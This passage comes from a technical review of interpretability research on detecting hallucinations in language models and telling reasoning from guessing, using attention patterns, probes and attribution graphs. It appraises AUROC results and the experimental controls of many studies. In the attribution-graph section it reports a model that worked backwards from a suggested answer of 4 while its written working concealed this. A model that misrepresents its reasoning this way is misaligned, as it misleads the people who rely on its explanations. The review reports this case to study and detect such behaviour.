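| Marked passages | Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Marked passages | Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Marked passages | Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked passages | Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Questions | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
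| Windows of 8 tokens | Summaries | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Questions | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Summaries | Questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The windows are the more realistic test, since nobody marks the relevant passages in advance when a detector is in use. In this test, hidden states were much better on the familiar task and lookback ratios on the unfamiliar one, where both did poorly. The high scores for hidden states may partly reflect leakage, because tokens from one response could end up in both the training and test data, and a hidden state contains a lot of information about the particular text.

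Chuang and colleagues also included the text-only control that the graph studies lack. They trained a text classifier on the same examples and tested it on marked passages from the other task, where it scored 0.551 for summaries and 0.710 for questions. An existing model that checks whether one text supports another scored 0.766 and 0.586. Lookback ratios beat both, which is fairly good evidence that they contain information these text classifiers don't capture.

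The classifier can also steer generation. At each step, Chuang and colleagues sampled eight continuations and kept the one the classifier scored best. This raised the share of faithful summaries on XSum, another news collection, from 49.0% to 58.6%. When the existing text-checking model, trained on about 731,000 examples, did the scoring instead, the share was 59.0%. The procedure only selects among continuations that have already been generated, so it doesn't intervene on attention.

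### Contradicting the input and inventing facts

Low attention to the prompt should matter most when the prompt contains the answer. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) therefore separates two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text. An extrinsic hallucination misstates a fact the model should have learned in training, or invents details about something that doesn't exist.

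They tested six models with RAUQ, an earlier method, and several variants of it. RAUQ is based on the observation that, in certain heads, attention to the preceding token drops when the model is going wrong. It gives each response token a confidence

$$c_t=\alpha p_t+(1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token, $a_t$ is the attention to the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The uncertainty of an answer is the average of $-\log c_t$, taken from the layer where it is highest. In the main variant, $a_t$ is the average attention to all prompt tokens.

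Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was the best method for detecting extrinsic hallucinations. When a model lacks a fact, the answers it makes up vary from sample to sample. Semantic entropy did badly on intrinsic hallucinations, apparently because a contradictory prompt leads the model to similar wrong answers each time. On a set of passages that contradict themselves, its AUROC with Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.469, compared with 0.709 for RAUQ and 0.722 for the prompt variant.

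The prompt variant hardly uses attention, so this result is weaker support for attention to the prompt than it looks. Each row sums to 1, so the average weight on the tokens of a 200-token prompt can't exceed 0.005. The second term of the formula is then close to zero, and $c_t$ is close to $\alpha p_t$. Another variant, which averages over all earlier tokens, has the same problem and also scored 0.722. Hajji and colleagues attribute the near-identical results of the two variants to low attention values.

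Without the attention term, the score is little more than the average of $-\log p_t$, the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.504 on these passages, so something else must account for the improvement, possibly answer length. If the first token, which has no predecessor, keeps its own probability, the formula adds $(1-1/T)\log(1/\alpha)$ to the score of a $T$-token answer. With $\alpha=0.5$, that is 0.35 for two tokens and 0.66 for twenty. Setting $a_t$ to zero and repeating the test would show how much attention contributes. Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise the AUROC on the benchmarks for these two kinds of hallucination, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

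The contrast between the two kinds of hallucination comes from semantic entropy, so this problem doesn't affect it. A detector can score well overall and still fail on one kind.

### SinkProbe

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* links hallucination to a shift from attention spread broadly over the input to attention concentrated on sinks. Its method, SinkProbe, trains a logistic regression on the highest sink scores from every head. The tests used seven datasets, including GSM8K, and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

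SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations, with scores from 0.757 to 0.896, but the margins are small. Its average AUROC over all combinations is 0.82, compared with 0.81 for lookback ratios, 0.81 for topological divergence and 0.80 for LapEigvals. The researchers also tried up to nine settings for the number of sink scores per head and reported the best for each combination, an advantage that lookback ratios and topological divergence didn't have. All the baselines were attention-based, so we can't tell from this comparison how sink scores would do against hidden states.

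The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt and is typically the special token that marks the start of the text. Weaker sinks are more often in the response, especially on GSM8K. Most of the top sinks are special tokens, spaces, punctuation or answer-format markers rather than content words. A detector based on these sinks could therefore pick up how an answer is laid out.

A sink affects the model's computation only through its value vector. Sinks typically have small value vectors, so a head can give a sink most of its attention without changing the computation much. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, SinkProbe relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors. This would make SinkProbe's signal more interesting, because such sinks can change what later layers receive.

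The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers compared the size of the attention output for hallucinated and sound answers at the tokens that mattered most to the classifier. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference was largest in the middle layers, where the classifier's weights also peaked, but some layers didn't fit the pattern. Because the attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors, a larger output may come from larger value vectors, a different distribution of attention, or value vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers acknowledge that the finding is a correlation and call for intervention experiments.

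### Divergence and dispersion

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention diverges from an even spread, averages this over the answer tokens, and trains a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether the answer is correct.

| Dataset | Type of question | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
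|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions, multiple choice | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that link several facts | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The TruthfulQA scores are based on only 216 examples, while Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and therefore 672 features. The GSM8K scores vary a lot between models, so the 0.945 for Qwen3-4B does not reliably predict how well the method would work with another model.

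Van Dijk checked whether simpler properties could explain the result, including the length of the prompt and answer, the final punctuation mark and the number of digits. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, each property alone either predicted correctness at close to chance or had a weak inverse relationship with it. This control is useful for short factual answers, but it doesn't cover GSM8K, where the model writes out its working and wrong solutions may differ more in length from correct ones. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights before retraining raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many heads carry overlapping information.

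More and Pawar (2026) study only mathematical problems in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They expect sound reasoning to keep attention entropy stable and failures to produce erratic, spread-out attention. Their main measure is the standard deviation of entropy across layers, calculated at each generated token and then averaged over the whole solution. They call it "temporal", although it compares layers at the same token.

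A classifier with this and three other attention features did better than one based on output probabilities:

| Problems | Model | Output probabilities | Attention features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 |

These are weak detectors, and the largest gain was measured on 254 solutions. The confidence interval for that gain, 0.057 to 0.095, is probably too narrow because its calculation treats 50 overlapping rounds of cross-validation as independent.

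The link to spread-out attention is also less clear than the title suggests. In the trained classifier, a high maximum entropy counted towards failure, but a high mean entropy counted towards success. Length could explain part of this, because the highest possible entropy rises as the text grows, and a longer solution has more tokens at which a peak can occur. More and Pawar report no baseline for length. They also label a solution as a failure only by its wrong final answer, regardless of the method used to reach it.

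### Opposite predictions on the same problems

The researchers expect errors to go with quite different patterns.

| Method | Pattern expected in errors |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Little attention to the prompt |
| SinkProbe | Concentration on sinks |
| Van Dijk's divergence | Spread-out attention if the model is uncertain, concentration on misleading tokens if it is overconfident |
| More and Pawar's dispersion | Peaks of spread-out attention and large differences between layers |

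The type of task explains part of this. A summary should draw on the document, so low attention to the prompt is a plausible warning sign. In a word problem, later steps should also draw on earlier ones. To work out 36 − 4 in the egg problem, the model needs the 36 it wrote itself, so low attention to the prompt at that step is consistent with sound reasoning. Lookback ratios still scored 0.816 to 0.843 on GSM8K in the SinkProbe comparison. This is possible because a trained classifier can count a low ratio in a given head either for or against an answer.

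The task can't explain the rest, since SinkProbe, van Dijk's method and More and Pawar's method all use GSM8K. The models differ, and Jalilifard and colleagues found that the direction of such effects can depend on the model. The patterns can also occur together, since an answer may have strong sinks on average and still contain one token whose attention is widely spread.

The high AUROC values don't settle the question either, because SinkProbe and van Dijk's method give every head its own positive or negative weight. Both would work equally well if errors went with concentration in some heads and dispersion in others. The SinkProbe analysis of important layers sums the absolute values of the weights, which removes their signs. To test the expected directions, researchers would need to report, for each head, how each measure differs between right and wrong answers of similar length.

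### Speech, noisier data and a new task

It is clearer where attention should go in transcription, because the model should move through the recording as it writes. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, show a head in Voxtral-3B whose attention moves through the audio in a correct transcription but stays on the beginning in a hallucinated one. They trained a logistic regression on four measures: the share of attention on the audio, the similarity of that attention from one step to the next, the entropy of attention over audio tokens, and the entropy over text tokens.

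The classifier's training data came from VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech collection, and its test data came from other VoxPopuli recordings and from CALLHOME, a set of noisier conversations. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, so the chance score equals the share of outputs that are hallucinated.

| Model | Test data | Hallucinated | Best method based on output probabilities | Attention |
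|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio | VoxPopuli | about 3% | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2-Audio | CALLHOME | 21% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Voxtral-3B | VoxPopuli | about 3% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Voxtral-3B | CALLHOME | 16% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Attention was clearly better on familiar data but worse on CALLHOME. With Qwen-2-Audio, the classifier flagged 76% of the CALLHOME transcriptions. Waldendorf and colleagues attribute this to a badly placed threshold, and argue from the similar scores on the two datasets that the features still work. But the chance-level score is about seven times higher on CALLHOME, so a similar score there means weaker detection. Using fewer heads, with 99 selected features instead of 3,840, raised Voxtral-3B's CALLHOME score from 0.55 to 0.64 but lowered its VoxPopuli score by 0.03.

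A classifier trained on transcription failed almost completely on translation, scoring 0.15 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.08 for Voxtral-3B, where chance is 0.05. Training on translation instead raised the scores for both models to about 0.44. The labels were defined differently for the two tasks, which may explain some of the failure. But the 50 most useful heads for each measure overlapped by only 8% to 32% between the tasks, which is consistent with much of the signal being specific to the task.

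### Sharp attention to images

The intuition about sharp attention is easiest to test with images, where we can see which area a model attends to. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three open models that answer questions about pictures. For each answer, they computed the entropy of attention over the image and counted the separate areas of focus.

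Neither the entropy of the attention nor the number of areas attended to was related to correctness. Over 3,090 questions, the correlations were −0.012 and 0.001, and both confidence intervals stay within 0.05 of zero. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.505 for each model separately, where 0.5 is chance, so the lack of a relationship there was not due to opposite effects in different models cancelling out. In one example, PaliGemma attended sharply to a single area but wrongly answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar.

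The models used the areas they attended to. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of the image with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. But a model can attend to the right area and still misinterpret it.

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same correlations. The two papers use the same three models and 3,090 questions and share most of their authors, so the second isn't an independent replication.

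The general lesson should also apply to text, because a language model can attend to the right sentence and still misread it. The near-zero correlation applies less well, because Mann and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens before computing the entropy, which can hide a signal from a single head. Most of the text detectors keep the heads separate and learn which ones matter. LLM-Check's attention score became much more accurate once a classifier could weight the heads separately.

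### Attention compared with hidden states

A trained classifier also found more information in the attention to images. Using all 32 layers of LLaVA, it reached an AUROC of 0.725, while a classifier on a single hidden state reached 0.956. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* says that the 0.725 comes from a separate setting, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable. The hidden state's advantage also varies between models, with an AUROC of 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

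Yes-or-no questions may favour hidden states over attention for detecting errors, because a late hidden state largely determines the answer the model is about to give. Suppose a model correctly answers all 500 questions about objects that are present, but wrongly says "yes" to 200 of 500 questions about absent objects. Every error is then a "yes", so a detector given only the answer has an AUROC of 0.69. Hidden states clearly contain more information than the answer, but access to the answer may explain some of their lead over attention.

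In text, the difference is much smaller. Binkowski and colleagues tested both approaches on Llama-3.2-3B with the same labels. Hidden states scored 0.850 on TriviaQA and 0.823 on TruthfulQA, while LapEigvals scored 0.836 and 0.829. Van Dijk compares these figures with 0.835 and 0.906 for attention divergence, but the second comparison is unreliable because the two studies labelled answers differently. Frasca and colleagues found that attention did better than a linear classifier on hidden states for questions about films but worse for arithmetic.

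Hidden states work best on data similar to the training data. In the window test by Chuang and colleagues, they scored about 0.10 higher than attention features on the familiar task and 0.07 to 0.08 lower on the new one. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether labelled examples from the intended task are available. For both, the labels in these studies mark wrong or unsupported answers, not guessing.

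## Graphs that follow the steps of a solution

The detectors described so far measure how connected or concentrated an attention map is, but not whether it connects the right things. In the egg problem, 36 comes from the 3 and the 12, and 32 comes from the 36 and the 4. A model that reasons its way to 32 should have links like these somewhere in its internals, though it's possible to guess 32 without them.

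A graph of steps can also come from the text alone. *LCoT-GV* (2026) treats each step of a written solution as a node and links the steps by using models to judge whether one statement supports another. Such a graph describes the written argument but not how the language model produced it.

### Recovering a reasoning tree from attention

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), Hou, Li and colleagues made an early attempt to find the steps of a solution in attention itself. They wanted to know whether models solve multi-step problems step by step or recall memorised answers. They drew each correct solution as a tree, with the starting statements at the bottom and each later step above the ones it uses. Then they tested whether a simple classifier could recover the tree from the model's attention.

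They used three tasks. GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, which requires identifying the k smallest and then picking the largest of those. LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules (ProofWriter) and answered school science questions (ARC).

The classifier's input was the attention that the last token of the prompt paid to each statement, averaged over heads. It first sorted the statements into needed and unneeded, then assigned each needed statement to a level of the tree. In both steps it simply copied the label of the most similar known cases, so it had little capacity to learn the task itself. Hou and colleagues scored each step as

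$$S=\frac{F-F_{\text{rand}}}{1-F_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $F$ measures the accuracy of the classification (an F1 score), and $F_{\text{rand}}$ is the same measure for a network of the same design with random weights. A score of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random network's, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Model | Answer accuracy | Finding the needed statements | Finding their levels |
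|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th smallest, k from 2 to 8 | GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0% | 0.06 to 0.26 | under 0.01 to 0.21 |
| k-th smallest, k from 2 to 8 | GPT-2 after fine-tuning | 91% to 99% | 0.77 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | LLaMA | 95% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | LLaMA | 86% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| ARC, one-step trees | LLaMA | 56% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The GPT-2 result is strong because the tree appeared in the attention only after the model had learned the task, and in a sensible order. The lower layers attended to the k smallest numbers, and the k-th smallest stood out only from about layer 10 of 12.

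The results for LLaMA are harder to interpret because its accuracy didn't track how well the tree could be recovered from its attention. On ARC, the needed statements could be identified from attention almost perfectly, but the model got 44% of the questions wrong. On ProofWriter questions with 24 statements, the needed ones could hardly be identified at all, yet the model was right 86% of the time. Either it answered many of these questions without identifying the needed statements, or the averaged attention doesn't show which statements it used.

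The high scores for levels in ProofWriter may also have a simpler explanation, which is that rules and facts are worded differently. A one-step proof applies a rule to a fact. If the model attends differently to the two kinds of sentence, the classifier can separate the levels even if the model never combines the rule with the fact. The random-network control doesn't rule this out, because a random network has no learned response to wording.

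Hou and colleagues also removed attention heads from the fine-tuned GPT-2. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank by size sharply reduced accuracy, while removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions had little effect. Hou and colleagues conclude that the model reasons by following the tree. But the task is designed so that position is irrelevant, so the result mainly shows that a task about size needs heads that respond to size. The experiment doesn't test whether the model collects the k smallest numbers before choosing among them.

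Evidence that attention follows the steps of a solution is easier to get in a model trained for a single task. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) reverse-engineered a transformer trained on a symbolic task that involves finding a path through a tree. The model's "deduction heads" moved up the tree one level per layer. A general-purpose language model may not organise its steps in such a regular order.

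### Three ways to find the sentences that matter

Newer reasoning models write out long solutions, so the steps are the model's own sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that the rest of a solution depends on. They studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. They chose 10 competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

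Their first measure, resampling, uses only the text. The model continues the solution 100 times from just before a given sentence and 100 times from just after it. The experimenters discard continuations that replace the sentence with one of similar meaning. The sentence's importance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the final answers without the sentence and those with it. Suppose that 80% of the continuations answer 19 and 20% answer 20 when the sentence is present, compared with 30% and 70% when it is absent. The importance is then

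$$0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58$$

A sentence that makes no difference to the answers scores 0.

One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary rather than 0110. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that end in the right answer rises sharply. *The Last Word Often Wins* demanded an immediate answer, a method that misses this effect because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that sentence 13 proposes. Across all the solutions, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than sentences that calculated.

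The second measure is based on attention. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention matrix into a table of sentences and computed how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours. Some heads, which the researchers call "receiver heads", concentrated on a few sentences throughout a solution. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation between randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so most of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

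For the third measure, the experimenters stop all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every head and layer, and record how much this changes the model's predictions for each later sentence. This is an intervention, so it can show that later sentences depend on the masked one. However, the model was not trained with this masking, which may cause some of the change.

### How well the three measures agree

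Resampling comes closest to this report's definition of reasoning, because it tests whether what follows a step depends on it. If attention shows the same dependence, the attention measures should rank sentences similarly to resampling. The table gives the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) over the 20 solutions. All comparisons concern effects on later sentences rather than on the final answer.

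| Measures compared | What they rank | Mean ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | Sentences | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and masking | Sentences | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Masking and resampling | Pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Masking and resampling | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The measures agree, but only weakly. If both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that in a pair of sentences, the one with more receiver-head attention also has more influence about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations between masking and resampling substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and resampling is noisy. They are right about the noise, but a map that ranks sentences this imprecisely can't establish which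 steps a particular answer depended on.

The measures also give different results for whole types of sentence. Sentences that check earlier work are among those that receive the most attention from receiver heads, but they have relatively little influence on the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score.

They then tested whether receiver heads matter for solving problems. The unmodified model was right 64.1% of the time on 32 problems. Accuracy fell to 27.7% when they disabled the 512 most concentrated of its 1,920 heads, and to 37.3% when they disabled 512 control heads, which were mostly other heads from the same layers. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but disabling the control heads still caused a drop about three quarters as large. With 256 heads disabled, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, and their confidence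 intervals overlapped widely.

An interactive web page, *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors*, shows the resampling measures beside a simpler score based on attention. The score averages the attention matrix $A$ over heads and layers, then follows chains of attention backwards from the answer. Each entry of $A^D$ is the total weight of all chains with $D$ links between two positions. The page gives no figures for how well the score agrees with the resampling measures, so it is only an illustration.

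The problem with the formula is that long chains end mostly at the first token, whatever the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so a chain that reaches it never leaves. In "Ice melts in spring", the share that reaches "Ice" from "spring" is 0.6 after one link, 0.84 after two and 0.94 after three. Hou and colleagues note the same problem in methods that accumulate attention across layers.

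### Attribution graphs

A graph whose nodes are tokens or sentences has no node for a step that the model carries out but doesn't write down. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that can include such steps. The nodes in its graphs are mostly features, learned units inside the model that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

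The features come from the transformer's MLPs, which attention maps leave out. An MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and nearly every layer has one in addition to its attention heads. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a transcoder, a substitute network that imitates the MLPs' output using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are the features. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for the possible next tokens.

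An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ is an estimated effect:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1. If a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.2, it contributes 0.6. With no other inputs, "say Austin" receives 1.6 in total. An attention weight, by comparison, shows how much one token draws on another but not what effect this has.

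The substitute is imperfect. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model ran in place of the MLPs, it produced the same most likely next token for only 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set was limited to prompts the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that make up the difference, so that the output matches exactly. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so if part of an answer passes through them, the graph doesn't explain where that part came from. A match in output also doesn't guarantee that the substitute uses the same mechanism as the model.

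The method also copies the attention patterns from the original model and holds them fixed, which keeps the effects between features linear. As a result, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended where it did. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images, still freezes the attention patterns. Attribution graphs can therefore provide evidence of reasoning, but they don't directly test whether attention patterns reflect it.

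### Recall through an intermediate fact

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

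The graph contained both routes. In one, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" features promoted "Austin" directly. The answer came partly from an intermediate step and partly from a shortcut, so calling it either reasoned or recalled would be too simple.

The researchers then inhibited the "Dallas" features in the original model. This weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on a representation of the state.

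An attention map has no node for the "Texas" step, because that word isn't in the prompt. Both the two-step route and the shortcut need information from the word "Dallas", so attention to that word is compatible with either. Attention in individual layers could in principle differ between the two routes, but the map wouldn't identify the intermediate fact.

### Calculations that were computed, made up or worked backwards

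The same study comes closest to directly contrasting reasoning with guessing. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which the model stated the result of a calculation in its written working.

| Stated calculation | What the attribution graph indicated |
|---|---|
| The square root of 64 | The model computed the result |
| The cosine of 23,423 | No sign of a real calculation |
| The cosine of 23,423, with a suggested final answer of 4 | The model worked backwards from the suggestion |

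In the third case, the prompt included a claim that someone had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so only a cosine of 0.8 would give that answer. The graph showed features for 4 and for division by 5 leading to 0.8, which the model then presented as the cosine. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square root case, the model answered 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

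The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, or 0.8 to one decimal place. A marker who rounds that way could label both the square root and the backwards calculation correct, but the attribution graphs and the changed suggestions distinguish them.

The evidence for guessing is weaker than the evidence for the other two processes. In the case without a suggestion, Lindsey and colleagues found no calculation in the graph, but say the model may have done one that their method missed. The model might also have favoured digits common in cosines. An attribution graph can show that an intermediate step took place, and an intervention can confirm it, but a step may be missing from the graph only because the transcoder has no feature for it.

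The backwards case also shows why the presence of intermediate steps isn't enough to tell what kind of calculation the model did. The model computed 4 ÷ 5 and its answer depended on the result, so by this report's definition it reasoned. But it reasoned from the suggested answer instead of the cosine, and its written working hid this. Readers can only tell by checking the labels of the features. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method treats the attention patterns as given.

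These are a few selected examples from one 2024 model. The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They also had a clear idea of what they might find in the calculation examples. An investigator who doesn't already suspect a made-up step would have more difficulty finding one.

Others have since begun to extend the approach. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens to build a small attribution graph for each sentence of the working. It aims to detect working that misrepresents what the model did, which is more relevant than correctness to whether the model reasoned or guessed.

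*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses attribution graphs to study how training for reasoning changes a model. When the model writes "Wait", the largest contributions come from features that promote words for backtracking. The graphs look similar whether the model writes the word in the middle of its reasoning or when a typo in the prompt seems to have confused it. Such a graph shows which features produced the word, but it doesn't establish that the model had found an error.

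### Predicting wrong steps from attribution graphs

Individual graphs take a lot of expert work to interpret. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether a classifier could instead detect wrong steps from summary statistics of the graphs. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, had the model solve problems, and computed an attribution graph at the end of each step. After removing the least influential parts, they described each graph with three groups of numbers:

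- **Global statistics** count the active features and include the probability and entropy of the model's next-token prediction.
- **Node statistics** record how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in.
- **Topological statistics** describe the shape of the graph, such as its density, its hubs and the length of the paths from prompt to output.

The problems were logical expressions made of "true" and "false" (Boolean), arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K word problems. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its hidden states. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps, with the best baseline for each task in the last row.

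| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The classifier beat every baseline on the task it was trained for, by a wide margin on arithmetic, but it transferred badly to other tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored only 0.570 on word problems, which also involve arithmetic, and two of the six transfers were worse than chance. Training on all three tasks together helped, but that requires labelled examples of every task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns. The poor transfer counts against the idea that faulty reasoning has the same graph shape in every task.

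Wrong steps were also rare, making up 0.2% of the Boolean steps, 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps. The Boolean test set contained only about 50 of them. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier had to also flag 37% of the correct ones, so only about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

### Which parts of the graph carry the signal

The shape of the graph contributed least to the arithmetic classifier's performance. When Zhao and colleagues removed each group of statistics in turn and retrained the classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.883 without the node statistics, to 0.896 without the global statistics, and to 0.909 without the topological statistics, which describe the shape. The groups overlap, so a classifier using only the shape might still do fairly well. But simpler statistics, such as how active the features are and the model's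 confidence in the next token, provide most of the same information.

In a plot of all the statistics, the wrong steps fell within a region that also contained correct steps, while other correct steps fell outside it. The researchers describe the outer area as a "zone of computational integrity" that only correct reasoning can reach. But correct steps outnumber wrong ones by at least 14 to 1 in every dataset, and a much larger group will usually spread over a wider area even if both groups follow the same distribution.

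The timing of the graph also raises doubt about what the classifier detects. In one test, the researchers computed the graph for a step before the model wrote it, at the end of the previous step. The AUROC was 0.860 on arithmetic, compared with 0.925 for the graph computed afterwards, and 0.703 on GSM8K, compared with 0.702. A graph computed before a step can't be a trace of how the model carried it out. It might reflect a bad plan or the difficulty of the step.

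The position of the step could also contribute. The researchers kept each solution only up to its first wrong step, because the correctness of later steps is ambiguous. In every solution with an error, the wrong step is therefore the last one, and its graph is based on more text than the graphs of the correct steps before it. Solutions without errors also supply late correct steps, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The classifier kept its advantage when the researchers compared expressions with different numbers of operators, but that comparison doesn't hold the position of a step constant.

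The GSM8K labels are also less certain than the others because they come only from a larger Llama model acting as a judge, while labels for the synthetic tasks were also checked automatically. In a sample of Boolean and arithmetic steps, the judge agreed with people 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, and people agreed with each other only moderately (0.42).

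### What the interventions changed

Zhao and colleagues also changed features in two arithmetic solutions that their classifier had flagged. In the first, the model had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It found that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The graph contained a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and let the model write the step again, the model added 7 to get 21 and then reached the right answer, 147.

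In the second, (−(5 + (4 × 9))), the model reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. This time the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature just before the faulty step. The model multiplied 41 by −1 and got the right answer, −41.

The researchers conclude that the structural patterns their classifier uses are causally involved in errors, but the experiments support only the narrower claim that these two features influenced which operation the model wrote next. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so suppressing one for multiplication may work much like forbidding the word "multiply". The researchers didn't alter the graph's density or any other aspect of its shape. They describe the first correction as a proof of concept, and two examples can't show how often such corrections succeed. Further tests could suppress other equally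 active features at the same step, and suppress the multiplication feature where multiplication is the right operation. These would show whether the change repairs a faulty calculation or just steers the model away from one operation.

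## How position and response length shape the map

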